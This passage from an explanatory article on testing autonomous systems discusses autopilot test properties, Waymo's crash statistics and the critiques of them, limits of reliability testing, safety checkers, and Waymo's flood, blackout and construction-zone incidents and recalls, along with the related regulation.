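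The paper calls the other property *determinacy*. If a car completes a manoeuvre from some starting state, it should also complete it when a test starts from any state along the way. Suppose a car overtakes a lorry, but when a tester starts a new run with both vehicles exactly where they were halfway through, the car brakes and drops back. The cause may be the software's internal state, which in the original run was already set to overtake. Whatever the cause, the first test covered only one route into that situation.

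Most of the eight open autopilots in the study lacked at least one of these properties. The paper concludes that testers can't yet get strong enough guarantees of autopilots' essential properties, and recommends designing them to be rational and determinate from the start. The result covers only open software in a few basic types of scenario, so commercial systems may behave better. But developers who assume that a system that passes hard tests would also pass easy ones now have a reason to check.

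The researchers also criticise the tests themselves. A test that no car with those brakes could pass leads to a *false rejection*, while one that is too easy leads to a *false acceptance*. In their example, a car approaches a green light at a speed and distance that let it drive straight through. It passes, but so would a reckless car. A better test would make the car change what it was doing. These criticisms don't affect the 3/*n* bound, which needs neither rationality nor determinacy because it limits only the average across scenarios.

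### The dispute over driving records

The largest such average comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive. The first two rows of the table are calculated from its published crash reductions.

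| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. A count of three is small, but chance can't explain the difference, because the 95% interval for the underlying number runs only from about 0.6 to 8.8.

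*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found fewer crashes. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for people, based on a small sample. The study covered about 50 million miles and 64 crashes. Its researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes were serious enough to count, and could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

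Critics object to what such averages leave out. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports Koopman's view that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he describes a failure around school buses that happened dozens of times despite at least two attempts to fix it.

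A fleet can have fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still fail systematically in one situation. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and illegally passes 1% of them. In 271 million miles it would meet about 27,000 buses and pass 271. If one in 1,000 of these violations injured a child, the expected number of injuries would be 0.27, while the fleet had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even if human drivers illegally passed buses a tenth as often as the car, the overall comparison would barely change. The failure would still be systematic, because every car runs the same software and would repeat the mistake until someone corrected it.

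Rare conditions are also numerous. If there were 1,000 different ones, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles, one of them would occur about every 100,000 miles. The fleet now drives two million miles a week, so it would encounter one several times a day. But after 271 million miles, about 67 of the 1,000 would still not have occurred. Other conditions are missing because of where the cars drive. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, and its comparison excludes motorways.

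The record therefore supports a claim about injuries on certain city streets in certain weather. It doesn't show that the cars handle school buses, or that a new release is as safe as the older releases that drove the recorded miles. Waymo accepts much of this. It says the comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough, and that it uses a separate process before deployment to decide whether to release new software.

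Koopman goes further in an online reply to a reader, saying that Waymo's claims are overstated, that it will be years before anyone knows how overall safety turns out at scale, and that society will judge robotaxis incident by incident. His caution is justified for other companies and for deaths, which Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles to assess. It is harder to defend for injuries in the cities where Waymo already operates. His prediction about society is about what people will accept, and he concedes that judging incident by incident isn't optimal on purely utilitarian grounds.

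Critics can misuse small records as well. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* contrasts at least 20 school-bus violations in Austin, which preceded a recall of Waymo's cars in December 2025, with the 100,000 driverless miles that Aurora's lorries completed without a violation. By the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 miles without a violation support only the claim that the rate is below one per 33,000 miles. Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026. Even if they had driven only a quarter of that when the violations occurred, their rate was about one per 260,000 miles. Aurora's lorries could therefore have had a violation rate several times higher than Waymo's cars and still have had a clean record.

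The conclusion also depends on which human drivers are chosen for comparison. According to Infobae, some critics think comparing new cars with a fleet that includes old ones mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than vehicles from 2018 to 2021, which suggests that newer equipment explains little of the difference.

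It is harder to decide what counts as a serious crash. Waymo's benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, or one per 4.8 million, whereas Koopman and Wagner's figure for New York taxis was one per 134 million. Taxi drivers are very unlikely to be 28 times as safe as other people, so the two figures probably measure different things. Waymo's rate of one per 90 million miles, based on three crashes, is far below the first figure but slightly above the second. A similar disagreement has now arisen over New York, with Miller (2026) disputing a report that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the city's hired cars but a significantly higher rate of serious ones.

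### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft controls have to meet far stricter reliability requirements than taxis. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets them. A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

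They then examined two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from the faults that developers have already removed. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its developers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after six. If the failure rate kept falling at that pace, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and testing at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years just to trigger the last one. The trend might not continue that far, and no feasible test could check whether it does.

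The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same input about three times in 10¹² inputs. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

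Testers can't establish independence by watching for joint failures either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in a century of testing. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and think the system hundreds of times safer than it is.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They considered the exception irrelevant to flight controls, which need at least ten inputs a second.

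Computing power has since weakened the argument from time. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulation at 1,000 times real speed, they would get through 10¹⁰ hours in about six weeks, and importance sampling could shorten that further. But the tester would need a simulator and an operational profile that include everything that causes failure even once in a billion flights, and checking either would take a similar number of real flights.

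The argument applies only to extreme requirements. To support a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours with 95% confidence, a tester needs 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 machines can complete in about four months. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood likewise calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

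For higher levels, an assessor needs other evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood say this usually means studying the software's internal design, the requirements its developers worked to, and how well the software meets them. They add that such knowledge is rarely enough by itself either.

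## What is done with the failures that are found?

Developers have four main ways to respond to a failure. They can check inputs before the software uses them, add an independent safety monitor, stop operating the system in the conditions where it fails, or change the software. For a learned system, changing the software usually means retraining it on the failures. Waymo's driverless taxis are a useful example of several of these responses, partly because US law requires the company to report safety defects to the government, which publishes the reports.

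### Checking inputs

Hutchison and colleagues reviewed the faults that ASTAA had exposed by corrupting robots' messages, and judged which ones a check on incoming data would have prevented. Checking single values would have prevented 58 of them. Such a check rejects NaN, infinity and empty objects, and enforces limits such as a maximum speed. Preventing another 40 would have required checking that several values agree. Neither kind of check would have prevented the other 14.

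Suppose a robot receives a map with a stated width of 100 cells, a stated height of 50, and a list of 4,000 cells. Each number is acceptable on its own, but software that relies on the width and height will try to read 5,000 cells and run past the end of the list. One line of code that compares width × height with the length of the list would catch the error.

The two kinds of check cover 98 of 112 faults, or about 88%. This figure is the group's judgement, since they didn't repair the robots and retest them. It is also biased towards input checks, because ASTAA finds faults by supplying bad inputs. The drone that circled indefinitely after its operator changed the home altitude received only valid values, so checking each value against its limits wouldn't have helped.

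After a check rejects a value, the software still has to act without it. If a car's speed reading becomes NaN, the software can briefly reuse the last good reading. But a car braking at 5 m/s² slows by 2.5 m/s in half a second, so the old reading soon becomes wrong. The software then needs another way to measure speed or a safe way to stop. A check for negative altitude could have kept Schiaparelli from releasing its parachute too early, but the lander would still have needed a correct height to land.

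A limit can also reject true readings. Schiaparelli was rotating faster than its sensor could measure, so treating every extreme reading as an error would have discarded real information. Hutchison and colleagues recommend that a component report errors to the rest of the system instead of failing or restarting silently.

### A complex controller and a simple checker

A safety monitor checks what the software is about to do, rather than the inputs it receives. Koopman and Wagner recommended such a monitor for driverless cars in 2016. In the usual design, one program, the *controller*, plans the driving, and may be large, learned and hard to analyse. A much smaller program, the *checker*, compares each command with a few safety rules before the vehicle carries it out. If a command breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with a simple fallback, such as braking.

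One rule might be that the car must always be able to stop within the clear road ahead. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at speed *v* needs

0.2*v* + *v*²/10 metres

Suppose the road is clear for 20 m. The checker allows the controller to command 12 m/s, because the car would need 16.8 m to stop, but it brakes if the controller commands 15 m/s, because the car would then need 25.5 m.

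The checker doesn't depend on how the controller computed 15 m/s. Its rule is so short that developers can test it thoroughly on both sides of the limit, and may be able to prove mathematically that the code follows it. Neither is practical for a large neural network that drives a car.

The checker still depends on knowing how much road is clear. If it uses the same camera software as the controller, and that software misses a pedestrian, both programs will treat the road as empty. The checker therefore needs its own sensors, or at least its own way of processing the data. If the checker is too strict, the car may brake for no reason and be hit from behind.

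The fallback also has to be safe. When Schiaparelli's software flagged its radar readings as possibly wrong, its only fallback was to use them anyway. A car's fallback is much simpler than a lander's because a car can usually stop, although a stopped car can block a fire engine.

### When stopping causes the problem

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

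Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. On the day of San Francisco's December power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up and cars waited in the road. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The same car may have stopped more than once. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

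Koopman told The Business Journal (2025) that this didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars. A fleet can get stuck even when each car follows its instructions. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive two, so almost no car has to wait. If a blackout raises the number to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute and reaches 600 after an hour. Clearing it would take half an hour even if no more requests arrived. A test with one car would miss this problem because the staff would answer its request immediately.

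Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue but also removes some human checks. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the outage, so a car that crosses more readily must still detect an officer signaling it to wait.

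### Restricting when and where the system runs

Narrowing the operational design domain is often the fastest response because it doesn't require new driving software. Waymo did this on 20 April 2026, the day one of its empty taxis reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

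The car had detected the danger, so the fault lay in how it responded. Government Technology reports that Waymo cars carrying passengers had already got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix during a storm in September.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It filed the recall on 30 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, although a letter from NHTSA (2026) dates the company's report to 1 May. By then, Waymo had used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. According to the filing, this was an interim remedy and the final one was still in development.

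Such a restriction works only if the operator learns about the danger in time. In December 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after an official flash-flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In Atlanta on 20 May 2026, however, roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. An empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour, Quartz (2026) reports. The month-old restriction had failed, and Waymo then suspended service in six cities.

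The next serious test came in San Francisco on 18 November, when more rain fell downtown than on any other 18 November since 1918. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Even so, the mayor said at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved her car to the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes videos of cars blocking intersections before Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m. Five days later, with another storm on the way, the company paused service at 4 a.m., as the mayor had announced the day before, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

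The restriction partly failed on 18 November, because Waymo knew about the storm and still had cars on streets they couldn't handle. However, the recall concerned higher-speed roads, while the reported cars were stalled and blocking traffic on city streets, which is less dangerous than driving into deep water at speed. On 23 November the restriction worked as intended, because the cars were parked and couldn't drive into floodwater. But a pause doesn't show that the cars have become better at dealing with water. Pausing earlier also means cancelling service on some days when the streets stay dry.

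### Retraining on the failures

To remove a weakness from a learned system, developers usually add the failed scenarios and the correct behaviour to the training data and retrain the model. The model may then pass those scenarios by memorising them, without having learned the general skill, so developers need to test it on scenarios they kept out of training.

Suppose a search finds 500 scenarios in which a car fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk. The developers retrain on 400 and hold back the other 100. If the new version passes all 400 but still fails 60 of the 100 held back, it has mostly learned the particular scenarios it was retrained on.

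Choosing the 100 held-back failures at random could make the result look too good, because searches often produce many near-copies of one failure. If the 500 failures came from 25 starting situations with 20 variations each, a random choice would probably leave variations of every situation in the training data. Holding back all the variations of five situations gives a fairer test.

The held-back scenarios also become less useful each time they are reused. If the developers keep adjusting the model after seeing its results on the same 100 scenarios, they gradually fit it to those scenarios too. The final check therefore needs new scenarios. The testers should also repeat the search on the new version, since its weak points may be in different places.

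Retraining can make other behaviour worse. Suppose a car fails on two trips in 10,000, one because of pedestrians at dusk and one for some other reason. If retraining removes every dusk failure but triples the others, the total rises to three in 10,000. The car would still pass a test made up only of dusk scenarios, so testers also need ordinary trips drawn from the operational profile.

A similar conflict can arise without any retraining. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles in its description of the defect. This suggests a behaviour meant for one situation caused a failure in another.

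### A repair that did not hold

Waymo's experience with motorway construction zones shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. In April 2026, on six trips in Phoenix, its cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. The company restricted motorway driving until it had made changes to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes that were closed for construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

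Waymo restricted motorway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. By 29 June the company had installed it on every vehicle that could drive without a person. Public motorway rides began to return on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

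On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's motorways (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV pointed out that Waymo had already taken corrective action over incidents in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended motorway service in other states too.

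The June repair didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many construction zones the cars had handled correctly before and after the update, and neither the recall filing nor the company's statements include those numbers. The November incidents could also have had a different cause. The filing includes no test results and no indication of whether the update involved retraining, so readers can't tell from it whether Waymo tried the new software on construction zones that its developers hadn't used in preparing the repair.

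### When a whole fleet fails at once

*Coherent failure* occurs when identical software makes many machines fail in the same way at once. If one of seven cars with the same software misreads a row of cones at roadworks, the other six probably will too, whereas seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake there on the same day.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each breaks down on average one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car breaks down each day, and ten or more break down on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If the cars instead all break down together, all 1,000 block the streets on one day in 1,000. The failure rate per car or per mile is the same in both cases.

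Cars can also fail together because they share something other than software. In the San Francisco blackout, they depended on the same remote staff. Some also blocked one another, and an article from Stanford CIS points out that certain cars may need to be moved before others can get out. This is difficult if the operator treats each car separately. In April 2026, at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Semafor doesn't give the cause, so the fault could have been in the driving software or in a service the cars shared.

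Identical software also has the advantage that one correction can reach every car quickly. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to all the affected vehicles on the day of the San Antonio incident. An operator can reduce the risk from a faulty update by installing each update on a few cars first. Doing so wouldn't have helped in the blackout, because the cars already on the road all relied on the same staff.

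### Which tests might have exposed these weaknesses?

The tests in the table are inferred from the published accounts of each failure. Waymo's recall filings don't list the tests the company ran beforehand, so it may have tried some of those in the table.

| Weakness | Test that might have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Confirmation requests overwhelmed remote staff | Simulate hundreds of cars and a realistic number of staff, then add dark signals until the waiting times become unacceptable |
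| The car slowed for floodwater but didn't stop | Search for performance boundaries while varying the water's depth and the road's speed limit |
| The flood restriction relied on timely warnings | Use fault injection to delay or remove weather warnings while simulated streets flood |
| Cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Combine different gaps between cones with different hazards in the open lane |
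| Cars still entered construction zones after the June repair | Test the repair on layouts from cities and road crews that the developers had held back |

The flood test also needs an oracle that fails any car that enters water it can't cross, because a check for collisions alone would pass a car that drove slowly into deep water. The simulator would have to model what moving water does to a car.

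These tests are easy to suggest after the event, but before it, a tester would have had to choose them from thousands of possibilities. The Phoenix floods, however, had already provided a reason to test for water.

### Requirements and advice

After the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that driverless fleets can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Official texts differ in how much testing they specify and whether they are binding.

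The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook covers the widest range of the methods described so far, including automatic domain randomisation and an automated search for outliers and performance boundaries. It also includes failure path testing, which examines what a system does after something has gone wrong, and runtime assurance, the military term for monitoring a system as it operates, as a checker does. The guidebook only recommends these practices, and it excludes commercial systems that aren't intended for military use. The department's binding policy is in other documents, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems.

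UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It calls for fault injection as part of that evidence. The standard is voluntary, so a company has to meet its requirements only if it claims to follow the standard or if a contract or law requires it to. The standard doesn't set a number of test miles that would prove a vehicle safe.

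UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, is binding in the countries that apply it and requires a check of how the system responds to a simulated failure in one of its units. This makes a basic form of fault injection compulsory, but it is a much narrower test than a combination of unusual circumstances. In January 2026, a UN working group approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving that also relies on a safety case. The United States doesn't use the UN system of approvals.

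US manufacturers must by law report and remedy safety defects, but only after someone has found them. California also sets conditions in advance. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that, under rules approved in April 2026, a manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and must submit a safety case. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, because by the 3/*n* rule even 50,000 miles without a failure support only a failure rate below about one per 17,000 miles.

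Some of California's new rules apply to whole fleets. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order all driverless cars to leave an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company could test whether it can comply by simulating such an order during a blackout, when many of its cars are already waiting for remote staff.
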